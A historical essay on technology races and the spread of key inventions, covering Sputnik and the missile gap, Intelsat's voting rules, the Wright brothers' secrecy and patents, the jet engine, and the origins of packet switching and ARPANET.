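A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. An object near the ground falls about five metres in its first second. The Earth's surface drops five metres over about eight kilometres, so a satellite in low orbit must travel at roughly eight kilometres a second. The Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that a fast enough object would stay in orbit, but no rocket at the time could reach that speed.

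An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) sends a warhead between continents at around seven kilometres a second. A state that has one can reach orbit by replacing the warhead with something lighter. The Soviet ICBM, the R-7, had power to spare because its designers did not know how much a hydrogen bomb would weigh and allowed for five tonnes. According to James Harford's *Korolev's Triple Play*, it could easily put a satellite of about 1.5 tonnes into orbit. A very small satellite needs a much less powerful rocket. Explorer 1 weighed 14 kilograms, and the US Army launched it on a modified short-range missile with clusters of small rockets on top.

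Both countries had taken German rocket engineers and equipment after the war, and both wanted to deliver nuclear weapons over long distances, but neither government was eager to pay for a satellite. The American research organisation RAND designed one in 1946 and predicted that launching it would affect the world as much as the atomic bomb had, but nothing came of the study. When the Soviet engineer Mikhail Tikhonravov proposed a satellite in 1948, the head of the artillery academy at first refused to hear his paper, fearing that people would accuse the academy of meddling where it had no need to.

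### How each country spurred on the other

The International Geophysical Year gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to launch satellites. It ran for 18 months from July 1957, and scientists from 67 countries eventually joined its coordinated studies of the Earth (Kohut, 2013, *Shaping the Space Age*). In October 1954 its organisers approved an American-sponsored plan to launch satellites, while the Soviet delegates said nothing.

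American newspapers and the CIA then took a Soviet article about satellites as evidence that the Soviets were racing to launch one. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) reports that no such plan existed, but that fear of one played a small part in President Eisenhower's decision to announce an American satellite on 29 July 1955. Four days later the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov told journalists in Copenhagen that a Soviet satellite would be possible within two years, although his government had still not approved one.

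The American announcement helped Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the R-7, who had been asking for a satellite since May 1954. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, which draws on declassified Soviet documents, describes how he won approval within about a month by proposing to launch before the Geophysical Year began. In September 1956 the US Army tested a missile in Florida, and Korolev heard a false report that it was a failed satellite launch. His large scientific satellite was also behind schedule, so he decided to launch a polished metal sphere first, containing little except batteries and radio transmitters. In the final week he brought the launch forward by two days because he wrongly suspected that the Americans had timed a launch to coincide with a conference in Washington.

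The Americans were in much less of a hurry. The army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 for Germany, proposed a satellite using mostly existing weapons. Eisenhower's government instead chose Vanguard, which was based on a naval research rocket but needed new engines, guidance and a third stage. According to Harford, the government chose Vanguard because Eisenhower wanted to keep the military out of a scientific programme and to send spy satellites over the Soviet Union later. A scientific satellite that crossed other countries first would help establish that satellites could fly over anyone's territory. American Spacecraft's *Key Events* notes that a government panel had proposed a science satellite in 1955 to establish this "freedom of space".

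Siddiqi thinks the United States could have launched a satellite by early 1957 if it had chosen to. The army received permission only in November 1957, after the Soviets had launched a second satellite, and it needed less than three months to launch Explorer 1. The Soviet lead in satellites therefore owed more to American priorities than to a lack of ability. The gap was longer for ICBMs. The Soviet R-7 made its first successful long-range flight on 21 August 1957, and the American Atlas first flew its full range 15 months later.

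### What the Soviet Union hid, and why people were shocked

The Soviet government kept Korolev's identity secret. Newspapers called him only the Chief Designer, he wrote in *Pravda* under a false name, and new editions of rocket histories left him out. The government also concealed the rocket's design, Sputnik's launch date and the location of the launch site at Tyura-Tam in Kazakhstan, though an American U-2 spy plane had photographed the site two months before the launch. Officials decided to announce the satellite only after it had completed an orbit.

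The Soviets were open about the goal. Besides Sedov's statement, the state news agency announced the successful R-7 test within a week, and a Soviet radio magazine published the satellite's frequencies in advance so that amateurs could listen for it. On 17 September 1957 Korolev told a Moscow audience, which did not know his real job, that Soviet and American satellites would fly "in the nearest future".

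Popular Science's *How the Stage was Set for the Satellite Race* suggests that Americans perhaps should not have been shocked, but many had not believed what the Soviets said. The few American commentators who noticed the R-7 announcement mostly dismissed it. Secrecy about the rocket made the public statements less convincing, because commentators who knew almost nothing about Soviet rockets could not easily tell a true claim from a boast.

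Anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit by hearing it pass overhead. It weighed 84 kilograms, while Korolev understood that the planned Vanguard satellite would weigh about 10. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons In Space* describes Sputnik as both a scientific satellite and a demonstration of technology for nuclear war, since the same rockets can carry satellites or nuclear weapons.

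Even the Soviet leadership did not expect such a reaction. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recalled that he congratulated the engineers and calmly went to bed. *Pravda* printed a short report on the first day. On the second, it gave the satellite almost the whole front page and led with a message of congratulation from an American scientist.

### Why the third country took eight years

Six more states launched satellites on their own rockets over the next three decades:

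| State | First satellite | Launch date | Time after Sputnik 1 | Origin of the rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | – | ICBM |
| United States | Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 4 months | Short-range missile |
| France | Astérix | 26 November 1965 | 8 years | Missile-test rockets |
| Japan | Ohsumi | 11 February 1970 | 12 years | University research rockets |
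| China | Dong Fang Hong 1 | 24 April 1970 | 12½ years | Medium- and long-range missiles |
| Britain | Prospero | 28 October 1971 | 14 years | Missile-test rocket |
| India | Rohini | 18 July 1980 | 23 years | Civilian space programme |
| Israel | Ofeq 1 | 19 September 1988 | 31 years | Ballistic missile |

The Americans needed only four months because they had done most of the work before Sputnik flew. France had some experience with small research rockets in 1957, but nothing that could reach orbit. The French government decided in December 1961 to build a satellite launcher, while it was also developing missiles for its new nuclear force, and France reached orbit just under four years later. The Soviet Union had taken about three years and five months to go from ordering the R-7 to launching Sputnik. France was therefore not much slower once it had decided to build a launcher, and about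 half of its eight-year lag behind the Soviet Union came before that decision.

Sputnik had shown everyone that a satellite was feasible, but many governments had little reason to pay for a launcher. The United States offered to carry other countries' satellites, and by the end of 1962 American rockets had put a British-American satellite and a Canadian one into orbit. Britain cancelled its own launcher a few months before the rocket's only successful satellite launch. Japan showed that a state could reach orbit without first building a long-range missile, although its university team failed four times before it succeeded.

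### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had extremely high priority and might even be a crash programme. Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

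The agencies had almost no direct evidence. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a panel of experts met in August 1959 to review Soviet missile tests. The panel had expected 20 to 30 new tests since its previous meeting, but there had been only 15, and it concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace. The agencies accepted this but still expected a large force, partly because the Soviets kept testing the R-7. They based their low forecast on the output of one missile factory and their high forecast on the output of two. In February 1960 they had not identified any ICBM launch sites in the field.

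The table gives their forecasts from that month, with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

A CIA memorandum from May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, records that the army and navy had forecast 50 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the CIA had forecast 150 and the Air Force 200. Even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high.

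Better photographs, intercepted communications and reports from agents ended the confusion in late 1961. Some of the photographs came from the new spy satellites, which could cover far more of the Soviet Union than an aircraft. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate, which lowered the count of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still believed there had been about 50 in mid-1961.

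### Belfield's argument about mistaken races

Haydn Belfield, who studies risks to humanity's survival, argues that secrecy can make a state race against a rival that is not racing. His two main examples are the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared a German bomb after Germany had decided against a full-scale effort. In both cases, talented people believed they were competing with a dictatorship for a decisive weapon, and they persuaded their government to hurry.

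Secrecy helped such beliefs persist. Outsiders could not check the missile estimates, insiders who dissented might lose their security clearances, and the government classified the corrected figures above top secret. Belfield thinks the false alarm may have brought the ICBM build-up forward by around five years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* makes a similar case, though it accepts that some sprints are justified. It quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who recalled that in 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had exactly four.

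The best reply is that the Soviet Union was racing, but with a different missile. According to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s, because they were too cumbersome, and to develop a smaller missile urgently. The analysts believed Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable. The later count supports this, since the number of launchers rose from 4 to 91 between mid-1961 and mid-1963. The Soviet Union also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of western Europe. The American programme had received top national priority in 1955, so the missile gap did not start it.

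This reply weakens Belfield's claim that there was no race, but American experts were still badly wrong about its size and timing. With an accurate count in 1959, the government would have known that it had several years to decide how many missiles it needed. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the estimates contributed to the crisis, but mainly blames the impression made by Soviet rocket successes in 1957. Secrecy can also lead people to underestimate a rival, as when Groves expected the Soviets to take 20 years to build an atomic bomb.

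The satellite programmes fit part of Belfield's argument better. In 1955 the Americans feared a Soviet satellite project that did not exist, then helped to create one by announcing their own. But they made that announcement publicly, so openness about a plan can also start a race.

### Intelsat: a shared system under American control

The United States was behind in rocket power but ahead in communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television between continents. In May 1961 President Kennedy announced plans for a worldwide satellite system in the speech that proposed a Moon landing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends the system's governance as a model for AI, his government chose to share the system because it wanted to win influence in poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system,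 but that would probably have served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president, to build the system with other countries.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a group for better terms. The result was Intelsat, founded on 20 August 1964. The founding treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 prospective members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and 15 European states, including the Vatican. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists 11 countries where the treaty first took effect. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications,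 could apply to join.

Each member's share of the costs determined its share of the votes. The negotiators based these shares on expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States 61 per cent, Britain 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany 6.1 per cent each. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined original shares to 17 per cent. The founders would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of the votes, and the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

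For important decisions, such as the type of satellite or the budget, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by 12.5 percentage points. The United States was the largest member, with 61 per cent at the start, so these decisions needed 73.5 per cent. The other members had 39 per cent between them and could not reach that figure without the United States, but the United States also needed some European support. If members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their help the United States could then outvote all of Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

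The United States had other means of control. Comsat cast the American votes, managed the system and chose most of the contractors. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but the treaty excluded anything to do with rockets. When France and West Germany later needed an American rocket for their Symphonie communications satellites, the US government insisted that the two countries use the satellites only for experiments, not commercial service. This helped persuade European governments to build their own launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

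The Americans had accepted from the start that they would have to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor on the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes from February 1973. A major decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their shares. The United States could no longer block such a decision unless at least three other governors also withheld their support. Comsat had lost its management role by 1979.

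Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union founded a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

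## Aviation: the Wright brothers and the jet engine

Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights on 17 December 1903. They had no government money, yet nobody in Europe stayed in the air for a full minute until almost four years later. The atomic bomb and the satellite came from large state programmes, so the aeroplane looks like the best evidence that a very small group can make a breakthrough alone. By contrast, three teams in two countries developed the jet engine separately within a few years.

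### Open exchange before 1903

In the late nineteenth century, most people who were trying to fly shared their results with one another. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes decades of this exchange through journals, clubs and letters. The experimenters treated their hundreds of patents as publications, not as claims to property. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal published his measurements of the lift of curved wings. He also patented a glider, but WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* reports that he sold only seven. Octave Chanute, a railway engineer in Chicago, collected other experimenters' results in his book *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) and exchanged letters with many of them.

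Economists call this kind of sharing collective invention. The term comes from Allen (1983), *Collective invention*, whose example was the iron industry of the Cleveland district in northern England. Nuvolari (2001), *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, applies it to settings in which rival firms freely release information to one another, and Bessen and Nuvolari argue that such sharing was not at all exceptional. The ironmasters had a product to sell, but *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025), a study of some 14,000 patents, finds that early experimenters in flight rarely wrote about starting a business.

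Wilbur Wright shared this attitude when he first wrote to Chanute in May 1900. In the letter, which *Afflicted with the Belief* reproduces, he explained his plans in detail and asked which of them others had already tried. He saw no reason for secrecy because he expected no profit from the invention, and he thought the problem "too great for one man alone and unaided to solve in secret". He already owned Chanute's book, and his proposed glider closely resembled one that Chanute had tested in 1896.

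### What the Wrights did alone

Lilienthal balanced his gliders by shifting his weight, and he died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur thought that shifting weight was too weak a way to regain balance, and that Lilienthal had practised far too little, with only about five hours in the air in five years. Wilbur had watched buzzards right themselves by twisting the tips of their wings, and he proposed twisting a glider's wings in the same way.

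The brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. Engineers estimated lift by multiplying together the wing's area, the square of its speed, a coefficient for its shape and angle, and a constant for the pressure of moving air. That autumn the Wrights built a small wind tunnel and measured up to 200 miniature wings. They concluded from their tests that the accepted constant, 0.005, was about 50 per cent too high, and that long, narrow wings worked better than the short, broad ones they had been using.

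The Wright brothers' main achievement was controlling an aircraft in flight. An aircraft can pitch its nose up or down, roll to one side, or yaw to the left or right. The Wrights used an elevator for pitch and twisted the wings for roll. But the wing with more lift also had more drag, which pulled the nose the wrong way in a turn. In 1902 they corrected this with a movable rudder, and practised with hundreds of glides. Then they added an engine and propellers of their own design.

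The longest of the Wright brothers' four flights on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. In a letter to their congressman, Wright and Wright (1905) reported making 105 flights near Dayton in 1904 and described a machine "fitted for practical use". American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* recounts that by October 1905 the brothers' third machine could bank, circle, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour.

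Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had far more money than the Wrights. After he had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896, the War Department gave him $50,000 and the Smithsonian another $20,000. His full-sized aircraft had a 50-horsepower engine, while the Wrights' had 12 horsepower, but *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* notes that the pilot could not control roll. The aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

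Langley had concentrated on power, but control was the harder problem. His pilot had no gliding experience and had to learn on the full-sized machine, which was launched by catapult from the roof of a houseboat, so each failure wrecked an expensive aircraft. The Wrights could crash a glider on sand, mend it and try again. Their method required careful measurement and a lot of practice, both of which were cheap, but no small group could have used it to make bomb material.

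### Two and a half years without flying

The Wrights stopped flying in October 1905 and did not fly again until the spring of 1908. They hoped to sell the aeroplane to a government, but refused to show it to anyone who had not first agreed terms, as Wilbur told his friend Octave Chanute in October 1905 (Wright, 1905, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). They asked France for one million francs, then about $200,000. In another letter to Chanute, Wilbur explained that disbelief was a bigger problem than the price. Buyers would think the brothers were lying if they showed too little, but might think the machine was easy to copy if they showed too much.

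Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, thought that any enterprising newspaper could now reveal what the Wrights had achieved, but that the brothers could still keep the details of construction secret. News of the flights did get out. Alexander Graham Bell read about them in a French journal in 1906, and wrote in his *Letter to Mabel* that he did not understand why they had attracted so little attention. Some details of the construction were also public. Chanute had lectured in France about the Wrights' gliders in 1903, and the American patent that the brothers received in May 1906 described their control system.

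Disbelief probably protected the Wrights more than secrecy did. Most leading French aviators thought the brothers were bluffing, just as Soviet officials in 1941 suspected that a genuine British report on the atomic bomb was a trick. Wilbur told Chanute that foreigners' doubts were "rather an advantage" while the brothers wanted privacy. But the same doubts prevented sales. In a letter of 27 January 1908 he complained that French failures had harmed the brothers more than French successes had, by making army officers doubt that any aeroplane could be practical.

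The brothers could have offered the machine to one government as a strict secret. Wilbur saw some advantages in this, but he wrote in a letter of December 1905 that they were reluctant to choose a government when they could not know how it would use the invention. He also found it "very repugnant" to hide something of such interest until it was out of date.

### How far behind the rivals were

European pilots took about three years to match each of the Wrights' early achievements:

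| Achievement | Wrights | First European pilot | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight of over 200 metres | December 1903 | November 1906 (Santos-Dumont) | 2 years 11 months |
| Flight of over a minute | September 1904 | November 1907 (Farman) | 3 years 2 months |
| Full circuit | September 1904 | January 1908 (Farman) | 3 years 4 months |
| Flight of over half an hour | October 1905 | Autumn 1908 | About 3 years |
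| Flight of over two hours | December 1908 | August 1909 | 8 months |

Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew 220 metres in front of a crowd on 12 November 1906. A contemporary survey, *Navigating the Air*, judged him hardly as advanced as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903. *Wake Up Call 2* dates the first attempted turn in Europe to 5 November 1907. Four days later Henri Farman, an Englishman living in France, made the first European flight of more than a minute, in an aircraft built by the Voisin brothers.

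The Wrights also helped an American competitor. In January 1908 they gave technical information to Bell's research group, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. Glenn Curtiss, a member of the group who made motorcycles and light engines, flew nearly a mile in public on 4 July.

Wilbur first flew in public on 8 August 1908, at a racecourse near Le Mans in France. He banked, circled the field twice and landed. The Spectator (1908) reported that he was ahead of everyone else in mechanical flight and that French observers admitted it. The French pilot Léon Delagrange said "we are beaten" (quoted by the First Flight Foundation). French pilots could already fly a circuit, but they made flat turns with the rudder and could not bank properly.

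European aviators caught up quickly once they had seen how Wilbur Wright flew. Progress' *Great Flight by Mr. Wilbur Wright* (1908) reports that Farman had flown 34 kilometres in 36 minutes, and that his new machine rolled little and was under very good control. Wilbur's contract required him to train three pilots, and he told Chanute that giving rides to French officials was taking up much of his time. In July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel, and by 1910 several European firms were making better aircraft than the Wrights.

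The Wrights therefore had a monopoly on controlled, circling flight for more than three years, but they did not fly for most of that time. If they had kept flying after 1905, they might have been much further ahead by 1908. Secrecy protected their design but kept them from improving it, and they sold nothing in those years.

### Control by patent

The Wrights' patent covered any method of setting the two sides of a wing at different angles to keep an aircraft level, not just twisting the wings. Curtiss used separate hinged surfaces, now called ailerons, and refused to pay for a licence. The Wrights sued him in 1909, and an appeal court ruled in their favour in January 1914. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) reports that the Wrights' company then demanded $1,000 for every aircraft made in the United States.

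The patent was much weaker in Europe. German courts cancelled it because the brothers' early openness had let information about the machine's basic elements appear in print before the patent was approved. French courts had still not settled the case when the patent expired in 1917.

American manufacturers made only 49 aircraft in 1914, and American fighter squadrons in the First World War flew European designs. Many historians blame the patent lawsuits. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents did not keep anyone out of a market in which the government was the main customer. *Patent Wars Sidebar* summarises their evidence that production, investment and patenting were all rising before 1917. Some of Mowery's evidence supports them: five of the nine founding members of the later patent pool started up between 1914 and 1917. He also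 notes that the American armed forces had bought few aircraft before the war. The shortage of orders alone could explain most of the American lag, although the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to have encouraged investors.

In December 1916 the company that then owned the Wright patent demanded 5 per cent of the price of every aircraft, and at least $10,000 a year from each manufacturer. The United States entered the war four months later. Military officials wanted aircraft quickly, and members of Congress introduced legislation to invalidate the patent. Under this pressure the manufacturers formed a patent pool, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, on 24 July 1917. Members could use one another's patents for a fairly small fee on each aircraft, and most of the fees went to the owners of the Wright and Curtiss patents. The pool soon held nearly 200 patents and lasted until 1975. *Fighting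 Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* describes how critics immediately attacked it as a monopoly.

The patent let its owners demand money from American competitors for several years, but it did not stop those competitors from learning to build aircraft. Enforcing it also depended on a government that was prepared to override it in wartime.

### Three teams and one engine

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards, which pushes the aircraft forwards. On its way out, the gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. A propeller becomes inefficient as its tips approach the speed of sound, so a jet can fly much faster than a propeller aircraft.

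Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The British Air Ministry was not interested and did not make the patent secret, so anyone in the world could read it from mid-1932. Whittle let it lapse in 1935 because he could not find enough money to develop the engine. In Germany, Hans von Ohain patented his own design that year and then developed it at the aircraft company Heinkel. Herbert Wagner led a separate project at Junkers, another aircraft company, with money from the German Air Ministry.

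Von Ohain wrote in 1979 that he had known nothing of Whittle's patent. The only evidence for this is his own statement, made more than 40 years later, and Whittle's patent had been public for three years when von Ohain obtained his own. Mowery nevertheless treats the jet engine as an independent rediscovery, because knowledge of turbines was widespread. Inventors had demonstrated experimental gas turbines in France in 1906 and in the United States in 1907, and a Frenchman had patented a turbine engine for aircraft in 1921, although his design could not have worked.

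Germany was well ahead in flying a jet aircraft, but not in running an engine or sending a jet fighter into combat:

| Achievement | Germany | Britain | German lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine runs on the ground | 1937 | April 1937 | Little or none |
| First jet aircraft flies | 27 August 1939 | 15 May 1941 | Over 20 months |
| Jet fighter enters combat | Summer 1944 | Summer 1944 | Almost none |

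Once both governments began paying for their engines, they kept the work secret, though not completely. Reports of the German work reached the American military in late 1940. The United States had no jet engine of its own. In 1941 General Henry Arnold, the head of its army air forces, saw a British jet fly and arranged for Britain to hand over the blueprints for free. German bombing was delaying British work, and American factories were out of range.

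The Americans had plenty of information. Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards concluded in 1924 that a jet engine was technically feasible but would cost too much to run at about 250 miles an hour. He was right about that speed, but jets have a large advantage above roughly 450 miles an hour. An aircraft also needs a different shape to fly that fast. The German engineer Adolf Busemann explained the value of swept-back wings at a public conference in Rome in 1935, but American designers made little use of the idea for another decade. They were very good at improving propeller aircraft, and their government paid for little basic research on anything else.

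After 1945 the technology spread mainly through people, captured documents and sales. Boeing's chief aerodynamics engineer reached a German research centre at Braunschweig on the day Germany surrendered. In a letter of 10 May 1945 he told his colleagues to study swept wings for their new bomber, the B-47, and asked that other American firms be told as well. By 1953 the United States had brought over as many as 700 German scientists and engineers, about two-thirds of them aerospace specialists. Others went to the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter.

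Britain put the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, into service in 1952. Several Comets then crashed because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of the fuselage. De Havilland withdrew the aircraft in 1954 and did not return to the market until 1958, the year Boeing's larger 707 entered service. The company lost its lead because its design failed, not because a competitor had discovered its secrets.

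### Did the Wrights do it by themselves?

The Wrights have a stronger claim to an individual breakthrough than Whittle or von Ohain. No one else was close to controlled flight in 1905, and a historian in American Heritage believes that Europeans mastered it in 1909 only because of the Wrights' example. An English inventor had patented ailerons, which control roll, in 1868, and the French engineer Robert Esnault-Pelterie fitted them to a glider in 1904. But the Wrights were the first to combine roll control with a rudder and learn to fly with both.

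It is harder to judge how long the world would have waited without the Wrights. On 1 January 1908 Wilbur repeated his prediction that an independent solution would take at least five years. Twelve days later Farman flew his circuit, though without proper control of roll. His flight was not fully independent of the Wrights, because their success with gliders, which Chanute described to the French in 1903, had revived French interest in flying. Esnault-Pelterie built a copy of their 1902 glider from Chanute's description and said it performed as well as the original, according to Dayton History Books.

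By 1908 the French had good light engines, cash prizes and several competing builders, and they were already experimenting with ailerons. They would probably have achieved controlled flight within a few years even if Wilbur had never come to Le Mans. Without any news of the Wrights' gliders, they might have started several years later.

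## The internet: one main funder, many inventors and open standards

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a computer network that the US Department of Defense began funding in 1966. As with the jet engine, people in different countries came up with the central idea independently. But the Americans published their designs from the start, and British and French researchers helped shape what followed. The United States gained great influence over the internet but never had a lasting monopoly on the technology.

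### How packet switching works

In the telephone system of the 1960s, a call occupied a line from end to end until somebody hung up. This wastes the line when computers use it, because they send data in short bursts with long pauses. Packet switching lets many computers share the same lines:

1. The sender's equipment cuts a message into short blocks, or packets.
2. It labels each packet with its destination, its place in the message and a code for detecting errors.
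3. A switch passes each packet to a neighbouring switch along any suitable free line, and keeps a copy until the neighbour confirms that it has arrived.
4. Each switch on the way does the same, so packets from one message may take different routes.
5. The equipment at the far end puts the packets back in order.

Telegraph offices already stored whole messages and forwarded them, which took minutes or hours. Short packets on fast lines remove most of this delay. A 1,024-bit packet takes less than a thousandth of a second to send at 1.5 million bits a second.

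### Who invented it?

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, wanted American commanders to be able to communicate after a nuclear attack. The telephone network depended on a few switching centres, so he designed a network with no centre. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations. With about three times the minimum number of links needed to connect the stations, nearly all those that survived even a very heavy attack could still reach one another.

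The Air Force offered to pay AT&T, which had a monopoly on long-distance calls, to build the network. AT&T replied that the network would not work and that the company was not going to compete with itself, Baran told Wired in 2001. The Defense Department then gave the job to an agency that Baran considered incompetent. He had the plan stopped in 1966 because he feared that a failure would discredit the idea for ten years.

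Donald Davies, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had the same idea in November 1965. *Interview of Donald Davies* (Pelkey, 2010) records his account of working it out at his dining table, after American visitors had complained about hour-long telephone calls that carried hardly any data. Davies coined the word "packet" and, like Baran, chose a length of 1,024 bits. He learned of Baran's work only after lecturing on his own idea, and Baran was sure that Davies had reached it independently.

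RAND had published Baran's reports by then, but the American officials behind ARPANET may not have read them. The Irish Times' *Who's the daddy of the Net?* says that these officials first heard of Baran's work from the British. Baran doubted this because he had talked to people at their agency many times since the early 1960s.

Leonard Kleinrock, who studied data networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says he came before Baran and Davies. His *An Early History of the Internet* (2010) says his April 1962 paper was the first to propose cutting messages into fixed-length pieces. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999) also credits him with the first paper on packet-switching theory, but he is one of its nine authors. The National Physical Laboratory's *UK role in Packet Switching* names Baran and Davies as the inventors, but the laboratory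 also has a reputation to defend.

By Kleinrock's own account, the 1962 paper analysed a single queue, and his model of a whole network used messages of random length. He has a strong claim to credit for the mathematics of shared networks, which Davies used to predict how well his own design would perform. Baran and Davies have a better claim than Kleinrock to credit for packet switching as a way of building a network.

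### ARPANET was a military programme but not a secret one

President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, in February 1958 in response to Sputnik. By the mid-1960s ARPA was paying for much of the computer research at American universities. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, wanted researchers in different cities to share a few large, expensive machines. He asked the agency's director for money and got $1 million within 20 minutes.

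Taylor hired Larry Roberts from MIT to manage the project. In October 1967, at a conference in Tennessee, Davies's colleague Roger Scantlebury told Roberts about the British design. Roberts adopted the word "packet" and raised the planned line speed to 50,000 bits a second, from 2,400 according to Leiner and colleagues or 9,600 according to Kleinrock. The designers wanted short messages to get a response within half a second. At 2,400 bits a second, a full packet would have taken 0.4 seconds to cross each link, compared with about 0.02 seconds at 50,000.

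In the summer of 1968 ARPA invited 140 companies to bid for the switches. Twelve did, but AT&T and the computer maker IBM did not. The winner, Bolt Beranek and Newman of Massachusetts, had less than nine months to deliver the first switch, a modified Honeywell minicomputer. ARPA leased the lines from AT&T. The first four sites were the University of California's campuses at Los Angeles and Santa Barbara, the Stanford Research Institute and the University of Utah. ARPA had to impose sharing to some extent, because many early sites at first refused to let outsiders use their busy computers.

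Engineers connected the first two switches, in Los Angeles and at Stanford, in early October 1969. On 29 October a programmer in Los Angeles tried to log in to the Stanford computer, which crashed after he typed "lo".

ARPA left the software for the connected computers to an informal group, mostly graduate students. In April 1969 one of them, Steve Crocker, wrote the first of a series of notes called Requests for Comments. Anyone could contribute. The notes followed the academic habit of sharing results but circulated much faster than journals. The work also had to be open because the sites had incompatible computers, and programmers at each one needed to see the shared rules to write their own software.

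UCLA announced ARPANET in a press release in July 1969, before the first switch had arrived, and ARPA demonstrated the network at a public conference in Washington in October 1972. Many people nevertheless believe that it was a secret project to build a network that could survive a nuclear war. The Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997) says in a footnote that the story about nuclear war is a "false rumor" that began with the RAND study. The armed forces later came to rely on the network, and in 1983 the Defense Department split off part of it, MILNET, for military operations.

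Baran's network was meant for nuclear war, but it was not secret. RAND sent the reports to libraries around the world, including Baran's volume on protecting messages from spies. It withheld mainly studies of specific weaknesses and some work on codes. Baran told Wired that Americans would be much better off if the Soviets also had reliable control of their forces. So even a military technology can be worth sharing with an enemy if it makes an accidental war less likely.

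### What came from France, and the switch to TCP/IP

ARPANET's original rules relied on the network to deliver every packet, so one lost packet could halt a program. Robert Kahn, who joined ARPA in 1972, was working on a network that sent packets by radio, where a tunnel or enemy jamming could cut off the signal.

In France, Louis Pouzin was building a research network called CYCLADES that handled this problem differently. It forwarded each packet as best it could, without guarantees, and the computers at either end checked for missing packets and sent them again. This simplified the network and made it easier to join networks of different kinds, since each only had to pass packets along.

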